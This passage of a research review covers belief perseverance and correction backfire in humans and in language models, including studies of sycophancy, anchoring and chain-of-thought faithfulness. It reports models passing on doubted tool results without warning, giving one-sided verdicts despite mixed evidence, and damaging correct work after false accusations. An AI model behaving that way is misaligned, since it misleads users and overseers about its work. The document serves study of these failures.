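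*Familiarity backfire effects* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, March 2026) reported five studies with 4,337 people on false stories about companies. Seeing a story again reliably raised belief in it, but in all five studies the increase was no larger than the decrease from a fact-checking label. Labels that called a story false worked better than labels that called it disputed. A correction shown the first time people saw a story also did no harm on later exposure.

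### How a noisy question can look like backfire

If corrections rarely backfire, one reason so many researchers thought they had seen it happen may be that people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Psychologists measure this by asking a question twice, with no correction in between, and calculating how closely the two sets of answers agree. If they agree closely, the question has high test-retest reliability.

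Suppose a man's settled belief in a claim is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on any given day he is equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5. A correction lowers his settled belief to 2, so he is now equally likely to answer 0, 2 or 4. In three of the nine possible pairs of answers (1 then 2, 1 then 4, and 3 then 4), he seems to believe the claim more than before. In a large group of people like him, the correction would appear to have backfired for a third of them, although it had worked on everyone. If their answers varied by one point in each direction instead of two, it would appear to have backfired for only one person in nine.

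Selecting a subgroup by its initial answers can make this worse. Because of regression to the mean, people who happened to give the lowest answer, 1, the first time would average 2 the second time, so a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that the correction had strengthened their belief. A control group that answers twice without a correction shows how much of the change is noise. In the vaccine replication by Ecker and colleagues, 20% of the control group had higher scores immediately after reading fact sheets about unrelated medical topics, compared with only 5% of those who had read myths and facts.

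Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found indirect evidence in the published research that noisy measurement can make corrections appear to backfire. Backfire appeared in 37% of the results based on a single question, but in only 8% of those based on several. Averaging several questions cancels out much of the noise, so we would expect this difference if noise caused many of the backfires. However, researchers who use several questions may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of questions made the difference.

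Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested the idea in two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some were about politically charged subjects such as the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that the British spread Marmite is made mainly from meat. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again, and the researchers counted how many people's ratings had risen by at least two points.

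In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of corrected people increased their belief in a false claim, compared with 24.0% of uncorrected people. In the second, the rates were about 14% with a correction and 25% without. (The published text attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but it also states that the rate was higher among uncorrected people.) No claim had a significantly higher rate of increase with a correction than without one.

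The rate of apparent backfire among corrected people ranged from about 3% to 34% across claims. It was highest for the claims with the least reliable answers, with correlations between reliability and apparent backfire of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Corrections did not backfire more often for claims that people considered important or believed most strongly, although the worldview account predicts both. Corrections of less familiar claims did backfire more often, but people also answered questions about those claims less consistently. Once the researchers took reliability into account, familiarity explained little or nothing more.

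The correlation is partly built into the measure, because more people will always go up by two points on a question with erratic answers. It shows that noise can produce a lot of apparent backfire, but not that every reported case is noise. A question may also be unreliable either because it is badly worded or because people have no settled opinion on the subject, as is probably the case for most Americans asked about Marmite.

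This argument applies less directly to the original experiments. Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups, so regression to the mean could not have pushed corrected students' answers in one direction. But a noisy question still makes small groups differ more by chance, and differences large enough to be statistically significant will usually exaggerate any real effect. The first weapons experiment was vulnerable to this because it had only 33 conservatives and relied on one complicated question.

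### What is left of the backfire effect

Nibat and colleagues found no familiarity backfire themselves, but they list 15 earlier studies of it. Six reported the effect, two had mixed results and seven did not find it. The evidence is less divided than it looks, because some of the six, including a 2005 study by Skurnik and colleagues, had no uncorrected group for comparison. These studies counted it as backfire when people misremembered myths as facts. People who do that have forgotten the correction, but they may still believe the myth less than if they had never read the correction.

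The best remaining case for a backfire effect involves particular people and particular sources. A denial from a distrusted source could raise belief in the claim it denies, for the reasons already given, and few experiments have used sources that participants think are lying. An effect confined to a few strongly committed people would also be hard to detect in a large survey. Neither possibility supports the general warning that corrections make things worse, which has spread well beyond universities. Nibat and colleagues surveyed 301 managers, of whom 69% had heard that corrections might backfire. Their average concern about it was 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

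Expert advice has already changed. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* tells readers not to hold back from correcting false information for fear of backfire, which it says occurs only occasionally. Nyhan has also changed position, arguing in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the 2010 finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. The published version, *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, recommends reducing the flow of messages from politicians and the media that reinforce false claims, and preventing those claims from becoming part of a group's identity.

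The American Psychological Association took a similar view in its 2025 statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which calls backfire effects "fairly rare". Just before this, the statement cites the 1975 suicide-note experiments as evidence that people keep beliefs long after contrary evidence has proved them false. That misdescribes the experiments, in which the evidence for students' beliefs about their ability was discredited but they learned nothing about their real ability.

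### A belief can fall and still persist

Failing to find backfire is not evidence against perseverance, because a correction can weaken a belief without returning it to its baseline. In the invented food additive example, the correction lowered belief from 80 to 60, still above the baseline of 50.

Most of the failed replications could not have tested perseverance. Wood and Porter, for example, tested claims from public controversies that many participants had probably heard long before the experiment, so they had no comparison group that had never heard the claims. Nyhan and Reifler describe three experiments by the political scientist John Bullock (2007) that did include such a group. In all three, people who read a claim and then learned it was false still differed from people who had never read it.

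The choice of comparison group also affected the results for the invented news reports. In the second experiment's immediate test, corrections clearly reduced people's reliance on a false cause they had read about. They then relied on it no more than people who had read nothing about the cause, so by that comparison the false belief had not persisted. They still relied on it more than people who had read only the denial. The denial had given those readers some reason to reject the cause, so they relied on it less than people who had read nothing about it.

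Nibat and colleagues found a clearer case of false stories having a lasting effect without corrections backfiring. They asked people whether the false stories were true and what they thought of the companies. The labels usually cancelled the extra belief that came from repetition, and the strongest labels more than cancelled it. But the stories had also lowered people's opinions of the brands, and the corrections only partly restored them.

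## Language models when evidence in the conversation is withdrawn

The 1975 debriefing experiment has a close equivalent for language models, with four groups of runs. Each run is a fresh conversation that ends with the same question. In the baseline runs, the model sees no evidence. In the evidence runs, it reads an invented report before answering. In the debriefed runs, it reads the report and answers, then learns that the report was invented and answers again. In the warned runs, it learns that the report is invented before reading it.

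The baseline, evidence and debriefed runs are enough to calculate the correction effect and the persistence effect. The warned runs help explain any persistence, as a similar warning did when psychologists told students in advance that their scores would be false. If the warned runs stay at the baseline but the debriefed runs don't return to it, the persistence must come from something that happened before the retraction, such as the model having already given an answer. If both end up equally far from the baseline, the report's presence in the conversation is enough to cause the persistence.

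A language model has the whole conversation available whenever it writes, including both the report and its retraction, so it does not have to remember the retraction as a student has to remember a debriefing. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for belief perseverance in a short conversation, though a model may still give the retraction too little weight.

No published study appears to include all four groups. Persuasion studies usually have the baseline and evidence groups, belief revision tests have the evidence and debriefed groups, and a few studies of untrustworthy sources have every group except the debriefed one.

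Results can be very misleading without a baseline that measures how a model answers when it has never seen the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), models judged 300 claims from supplied material. In one condition, they received only material about other claims, which gave them no basis for a verdict. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave when it had the relevant evidence. If the researchers had shown it the evidence and then withdrawn it, those 33 unchanged verdicts would have looked like perseverance.

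### How far evidence moves an answer

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared models' answers without evidence to their answers after reading several kinds of evidence. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. They made conflicting evidence by replacing the sentences of a true explanation with sentences that contradicted them. Irrelevant evidence was an explanation for another question. Coincidental evidence was an explanation in which the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory. The table shows how GPT-4o did on 200 science questions.

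| Evidence | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| True | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 0.880 |

True evidence raised both figures and conflicting evidence lowered both. Irrelevant evidence should have changed nothing, but it lowered confidence slightly more than conflicting evidence did. GPT-3.5 had more trouble with arithmetic, where contradictory explanations raised its average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The confidence scores apply to whatever answer the model gave, which may change between conditions. Unlike the ratings in most human experiments, they therefore do not track belief in a single claim.

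The coincidental evidence is the closest of these to discredited evidence, because the text shows that its author had no good grounds for the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy still rose by 15 points, while its confidence fell slightly. It evidently used the answer in the text without becoming more confident in it, an influence that a study recording only confidence would have missed. Accuracy rose because the guesses happened to be right, but a model that used a wrong guess in the same way would answer incorrectly.

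Language models may also accept a false claim more readily than the true one that would replace it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated colleagues and asked again. When the colleagues were divided, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, 47.3 percentage points more than when the colleagues were divided. When all six agreed on the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, an increase of 18.8 points.

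The choice of comparison exaggerates this difference. Among the divided colleagues, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. This would have kept the first figure low and the second high. Qu et al. also point out that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder. The four models also differed greatly, as the table shows.

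| Model | Right answers abandoned (colleagues divided, then all wrong) | Wrong answers corrected (colleagues divided, then all right) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% to 95.5% | 55.6% to 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% to 79.6% | 44.0% to 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% to 61.3% | 24.4% to 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% to 18.4% | 3.2% to 5.0% |

Qwen followed unanimous colleagues almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and Gemma hardly ever did. Mistral was swayed more when the colleagues agreed on the right answer than when they agreed on a wrong one. "Easier to mislead than to correct" therefore fits the average and Llama, but not language models in general. The experiment also never told the models that the colleagues did not exist, which is the step that matters most for perseverance.

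### Removing a premise

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests what happens when a conclusion loses its support by turning existing logic puzzles into short conversations. The model reads some premises and says whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. It then sees a slightly altered list of premises and answers again. The change either removes a premise the statement rests on or adds one that supports the statement, defeats it or is irrelevant.

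In a made-up item of the same form, the premises are that Erin is quiet, that quiet people are careful, and that careful people are trusted. Given the statement "Erin is trusted", the model should answer "true". If the premise that Erin is quiet is then removed, nothing connects Erin to being careful or trusted, so the right answer becomes "uncertain". "False" would be wrong, because people could trust Erin for some other reason. Removing a premise in this way is purely undercutting, which makes it a better test of perseverance than most experiments on people.

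The models could not reason in writing before they answered. Dhanda took whichever of "true", "false" and "uncertain" a model gave the highest probability as its answer. In the table, the last number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights, and Phi-4-mini has nearly 4 billion. Inertia is how often a model repeated a correct first answer after the right answer had changed.

| Model | Items | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after the change | Inertia | "Uncertain" after the change |
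|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.200 | 35% |

The smallest model's apparent improvement came from answering "uncertain" to all 30 revised questions, which was correct for 12 of them. Qwen3-1.7B got 20 of the 30 items right at first and 14 after the change. It was right on every item that added a supporting premise and wrong on every item that removed a premise or added a defeating fact.

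Dhanda concludes that models give up beliefs less readily than they gain them. Zeng and Zhang (2026) found a similar imbalance using intensive-care records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They asked a model with 8 billion weights to estimate the risk that a patient would soon need a ventilator. Much worse breathing measurements raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while an equally large improvement lowered it by 26. Part of that gap arose because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some of it remained after they adjusted for this. A model trained on medical writing might also have learned to be cautious about good news.

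Some wrong answers to DeltaLogic's puzzles may reflect poor logic rather than a failure to revise. Qwen3-1.7B never answered "uncertain" to a revised question, although that is the right answer whenever a premise is removed. It may have kept its earlier conclusion despite the change, or it may have made a logical error, treating the remaining premises as sufficient, that would have led it to answer "true" even if it had seen only the shortened list. In the second case, the persistence effect would be zero. Asking the same model about the shortened list in a new conversation would distinguish the two explanations, but DeltaLogic has no such baseline runs. It also has only 20 or 30 items per model, too few to give precise rates for any one kind of change.

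*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It describes a program that records which statements in a conversation still stand and passes only those to the model. One test consists of a long series of facts, 35% to 40% of which are replaced along the way, followed by questions about the current ones. On questions that needed only a single fact, accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 across models without the program, and from 0.94 to 0.98 with it. The models could evidently use the current facts once the outdated ones were gone, so their trouble was keeping track of what had changed. However, the program also shortened the text a lot, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

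Models make logical errors on harder problems. *ArgGYM* (2026) splits this kind of reasoning into twelve tasks, including finding what supports a claim, identifying what defeats it, and revising the conclusion. The models it tested could often reconstruct much of an argument without solving the whole problem, so a wrong final answer does not show which step went wrong.

### New facts that defeat a conclusion

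*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used longer conversations and larger models. Its program generates problems about nonsense words such as Kitylu and Atool, so a model cannot answer from what it learned in training. For example, if anything Atool is normally Deraw, and Kitylu is Atool, the model should conclude that Kitylu is Deraw unless a later fact makes it an exception. The model receives further facts one at a time and, after each, outputs whether the conclusion holds (yes, no or unknown). In some problems, it also classifies the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

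The researchers tested nine models on 900 conversations, running one of the models both with and without extended step-by-step reasoning. For cases where a model had just answered "yes", they compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. The table gives the difference in percentage points for seven of the ten set-ups. The inheritance problems concern categories that pass their properties down to subcategories.

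| Model | General rules with exceptions | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the facts that defeated a conclusion. GPT-5-mini did so after 20.3%, although it correctly labelled 95.4% of the same facts as weakening the conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 85.1% correctly but revised its answer after 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues describe this gap as knowing the right answer without giving it.

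That description may overstate what the models understood. Llama also labeled negative-sounding facts as weakening a conclusion in 83.9% of the cases where the conclusion had already failed and the facts made no difference. It may have been responding only to the negative wording. When the researchers asked first about the effect of a new fact, Gemma-4-31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80% to 41%. Because the labels depend so heavily on the order of the questions, they are weak evidence that a model knew its conclusion had failed.

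The two answers are also less inconsistent than they look. In ordinary language, a fact can weaken a conclusion and still leave it more likely than not, so "weakened, but yes" is a sensible answer. The test's formal rules require a change to "no", and a model that interpreted them loosely could appear to persist in a belief when it had only misinterpreted the task.

Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions from 67 points to 1, which suggests that the usual failure was in working out the consequences of a new fact. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points. Its failures seem to have been short-lived, since when the right answer changed during a problem, it kept its first answer throughout in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

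The defeating facts are rebutting evidence, because they make the right answer "no" rather than "unknown". The results therefore show resistance to contrary evidence, which is broader than perseverance. They do have a kind of baseline, because "unknown" is the only reasonable answer about nonsense words before the model is given the premises.

Other researchers have found models acting against evidence they had identified themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. When they gave a one-sided verdict despite mixed evidence, their lists usually included evidence for the other side, though two openly available models included such evidence less often (in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes models that doubted a search result or a program's output in their written reasoning,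 then passed it on to the user without a warning.

### Discrediting a source in advance

The most precise evidence about warned runs comes from very small models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 2 to 3 billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. They repeated each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how it changed the probability of that option. In further tests on two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, they also told the model how accurate the source was.

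The questions had four options, so we can calculate how much a hint should count. Suppose a source picks the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option B is right, the source names B with probability *r*. If another option is right, it names B with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Hearing "B" should therefore multiply the odds on B by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). If the source is right 25% of the time, this factor is 1 and the hint is worthless. If it is right 5% of the time, the factor is about 0.16, so the hint is evidence against B.

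Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the suggested option even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 361, but on average it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The average shift would take an option from 50% to about 61% when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", and to at least 88% when it was a dog's opinion.

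These models did respond when a hint ruled an option out. If a professor said that the answer was not B, the average shift would lower B's probability from 50% to about 4% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. The models could therefore use evidence against an answer (rebutting evidence), but they made little use of information that a source was worthless (undercutting evidence). Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage also weakened its influence without removing it.

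Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found something similar when models grade written work. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and in some runs the instructions included a randomly chosen low score, presented as coming from an earlier attempt. Seven of the models gave lower scores in those runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. This was not obviously a mistake, because nothing indicated to the models that the score was random, and an earlier grader's opinion is normally useful evidence. Telling a model to disregard the earlier score is a better test. Doing so did not reduce the total effect, but for grading, the researchers tried it on only one combination of model and task.

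Comparing a warning with a debriefing requires giving the model the same correction before the false evidence in some runs and after it in others. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, using misunderstandings instead of false evidence. For example, a user might ask for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and later explain that the review is an engineering inquiry, not a board meeting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 54.2% of tasks successfully when the request was clear from the start, 50.0% when the clarification came before the ambiguous request, and 42.8% when it came afterwards. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 62.3%, 55.4% and 45.7%.

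The late clarification did more harm than the early one, although both conversations contained the same information. Traces of the abandoned reading were most common in code, where an early assumption can affect the whole structure of a program. Explicitly telling the model to discard its earlier interpretation reduced these traces. One likely cause is what *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) calls contextual inertia, the tendency to stick to earlier reasoning. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results, and a misread request is not quite the same as a discredited report.

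The table shows which groups each of these studies includes.

| Study | Baseline | Evidence | Debriefed | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dhanda | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Only through nonsense words | Yes | Yes, by contrary facts | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
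| Lin and colleagues | Yes, a clear request | No | Yes, a late clarification | Yes, an early clarification |

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

False evidence influences large models. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 96% of a set of false claims correctly when given no fabricated evidence, but only 57% when given the most damaging version. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in three older or smaller models.

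The reliability of a source barely affected the small models, but it does seem to affect larger ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim's source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's. Telling a model that the user would never see its reply made little difference, so pleasing the user is not the main explanation.

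Language models can be sensitive to the reliability of evidence and still weigh it incorrectly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) started with a model's answer given no evidence, then added up to 16 pieces of evidence one at a time. All the models moved their answers in the right direction. On a scale where 1 means a model gives evidence its proper weight, a version of Qwen3 without training for the task scored 0.13, a model trained for it scored 0.89, and the leading commercial models fell in between.

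Fairly large models can also fail to correct a wrong initial answer. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models discussed questions after some had received misinformation. Models that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in 10% to 36% of cases for Llama-3.3, 10% to 23% for GLM-4.7 and 17% to 27% for GPT-OSS. This is persistence despite argument, because the other models only disagreed with them and nobody told them that their information was false.

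Large models can also fail to revise a conclusion when given facts that defeat it, and GPT-5.1 was among the worst. Gemma-4-31B revised far more readily than GPT-5.1 on rules with exceptions, so size does not predict the outcome within a generation. It is unknown whether the newer models share this failure. Shapira and colleagues never withdrew a claim after a model had accepted it, so their results do not measure how much of the claim's influence would remain.

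### Models that revise too much

Some models give up conclusions they should keep. In one part of the nonsense-word tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested models that work on computer files by falsely accusing them of a mistake. In the worst condition, the models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to agree at once that they had made the mistake, while stronger ones often found saved evidence that the work was sound but still damaged it.

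In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model that began with a strong belief in a hypothesis read 25 facts supporting it and 25 contradicting it. Such balanced evidence should have left much of that belief in place, and the rules of probability gave an updated estimate of 0.74. The model's own estimate dropped to 0.51, about what the evidence alone would suggest. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found no sign of entrenchment when models planned a series of experiments. The first batch of results replaced most of their prior beliefs.

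These findings are compatible with the models' tendency to keep their earlier conclusions in the logic tests. In the last two studies, the models' initial beliefs came from training, and the new evidence was in the conversation. In the logic tests, the original premises were in the conversation too. Models may tend to favour text in the conversation over what they learned in training, but have more trouble when one part of the conversation cancels another. This is at best a partial explanation, because the low weights that models gave to scientific evidence fit it less well.

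When Shapira and colleagues included questions that models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to stop models from giving in to users also made them less willing to accept good information. A debriefing experiment on models therefore also needs runs in which somebody falsely claims that a genuine report was invented. Otherwise, a model that abandons any evidence as soon as someone objects would get a perfect score.

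## Do a model's stated reasons hold up its answer?

Suppose a model recommends one of two suppliers and gives its lower price as the reason. The user points out that the price was a misprint, and the model still recommends the same supplier. This may be belief perseverance, or the price may never have influenced the recommendation.

Researchers know what a model was given when they supply a premise and then withdraw it. Reasons that a model writes itself are harder to test, but most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on everything already written, so researchers can stop the reasoning early or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer is the same without the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it.

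### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard versions of both tests. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning on each question, most three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In the other, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6% and picked a wrong option.

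The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while its accuracy on algebra rose from 28% to 43% when it could reason first. It evidently didn't need its reasons for the easy questions, so a user would have learned very little by refuting those reasons.

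Reasoning can also determine a model's answer without making it more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other question set except algebra. Measuring only the change in accuracy would have missed this dependence.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited just from having more text to process before it answered. The dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so where the reasoning did help, the benefit probably came from its content. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

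### Reasoning models often settle early

The model in those experiments wrote a few sentences when prompted. Newer reasoning models are further trained to write at length before answering, and they often question their own steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied the truncation test to three of these models, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. They made the model answer after every sentence and recorded its confidence in each answer.

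Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the type of problem, while the largest jump in Google's Gemma 4 came after 13% to 23%. The models then kept writing, often with phrases that suggested doubt or rechecking, but their answers stayed the same.

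The researchers next altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its original answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat favours the later text, because the model still had all of its correct early reasoning when the later numbers were changed, but had only the damaged part when the earlier ones were. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was not simply ignoring that text.

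These results also come only from problems where reasoning made a large difference. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case where the model could answer correctly without it. The figures therefore show which part of the reasoning matters when some of it does, but not how often a model's reasoning matters at all.

A model can also keep its answer because it notices the mistake and works around it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine openly available reasoning models at five points in their reasoning. They inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters or unrelated text, then let the models continue. In most conditions the models nearly always recovered, and larger models recovered more reliably. The models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" before returning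 to correct reasoning, and some disruptions more than doubled the length of the reasoning. All nine models had already solved every problem used in the study, which made recovery easier.

This repair is a third explanation for the supplier recommendation. The model may have relied on the price, accepted that the price was wrong, and then found that the delivery times favoured the same supplier. In that case it updated properly, even though its recommendation didn't change.

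In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to distinguish between a model ignoring a mistake in its reasoning, repairing it and following it. They corrupted one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a model without special training in reasoning.

| Type of question | Accuracy before any change | Followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer |
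|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and professional knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on its written reasoning. The kinds of mistake also differed between the rows, with altered numbers in the mathematics problems and false statements in the others. But the pattern remained when Jia and Mu matched the kinds of mistake. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of the school mathematics cases, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed mistakes less often.

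Jia and Mu were less successful at determining whether a model had ignored the mistake or repaired it. They used another language model to classify the responses, and depending on its instructions, it labelled from 4% to 89% of the surviving answers as ignoring the mistake. Two human annotators agreed perfectly on whether the model had followed the mistake, but they often saw no correction where the classifier had reported one. A model can repair a step without mentioning it, so the text alone doesn't always show whether it did.

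A model can't do some tasks without written reasoning. It can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next piece of text, so if each step of a long calculation needs the result of the last, it has to write down the intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues mathematically that on the most sequential tasks, accuracy depends entirely on the content of the written reasoning, however the model was trained. Practical systems can also depend on it heavily. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that reasons before choosing its movements. Replacing its reasoning with different reasoning lowered its navigation score from 72% to 12%, although it could still see its surroundings.

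### What an altered chain can and cannot show

Altering a model's stated reasoning can change its answer even when the reasoning didn't produce that answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that many tests mainly detect whether a model copies the last line. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems usually end by stating the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. The same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points when the sentence stating the answer had been removed first.

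Garcia also gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. A model with 14 billion followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, and one with 32 billion did so in about 1%. The working came from the test set rather than from the models, so the experiment shows how a model reads finished reasoning, not how it would have reached an answer itself.

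In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing a model's written reasoning with directly changing its internal activity. Their models looked up chains of made-up facts and named each intermediate result. The researchers either replaced one of these names in the text, or left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that point with activity from a run that had produced a different name. Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the new name 88.2% of the time when they edited the text and 76.9% of the time when they changed the internal activity.

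They conclude that text editing exaggerates how much the stated steps contribute. Part of the gap could come from the internal method, which worked only 83% of the time even when used to replace the underlying fact in the question. On either measure, most of this model's stated steps did influence its answers. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on them less, and its figure for the internal test fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. This drop suggests that harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its reasoning. A weak model may instead lose track of what it has written.

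Removing reasoning can mislead too, because it also takes away the format in which the model normally works. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Without any reasoning, it intervened almost every time. But when the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text, the content of the reasoning had only a modest effect. *CRoS* (2026) describes a related problem in training. If researchers reward a model whenever cutting its reasoning changes its answer, the model learns to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and its answers change because they are closer to guesses.

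### When a model can see its earlier answer

A model's answer becomes part of the conversation and can influence what the model says next. This could cause the model to keep its answer even if the original reasons no longer have any effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured this influence by hiding the answer from the model.

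Researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. The model then received advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The first answer was visible to the model in half of the runs, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx", which left the model with no record of its choice.

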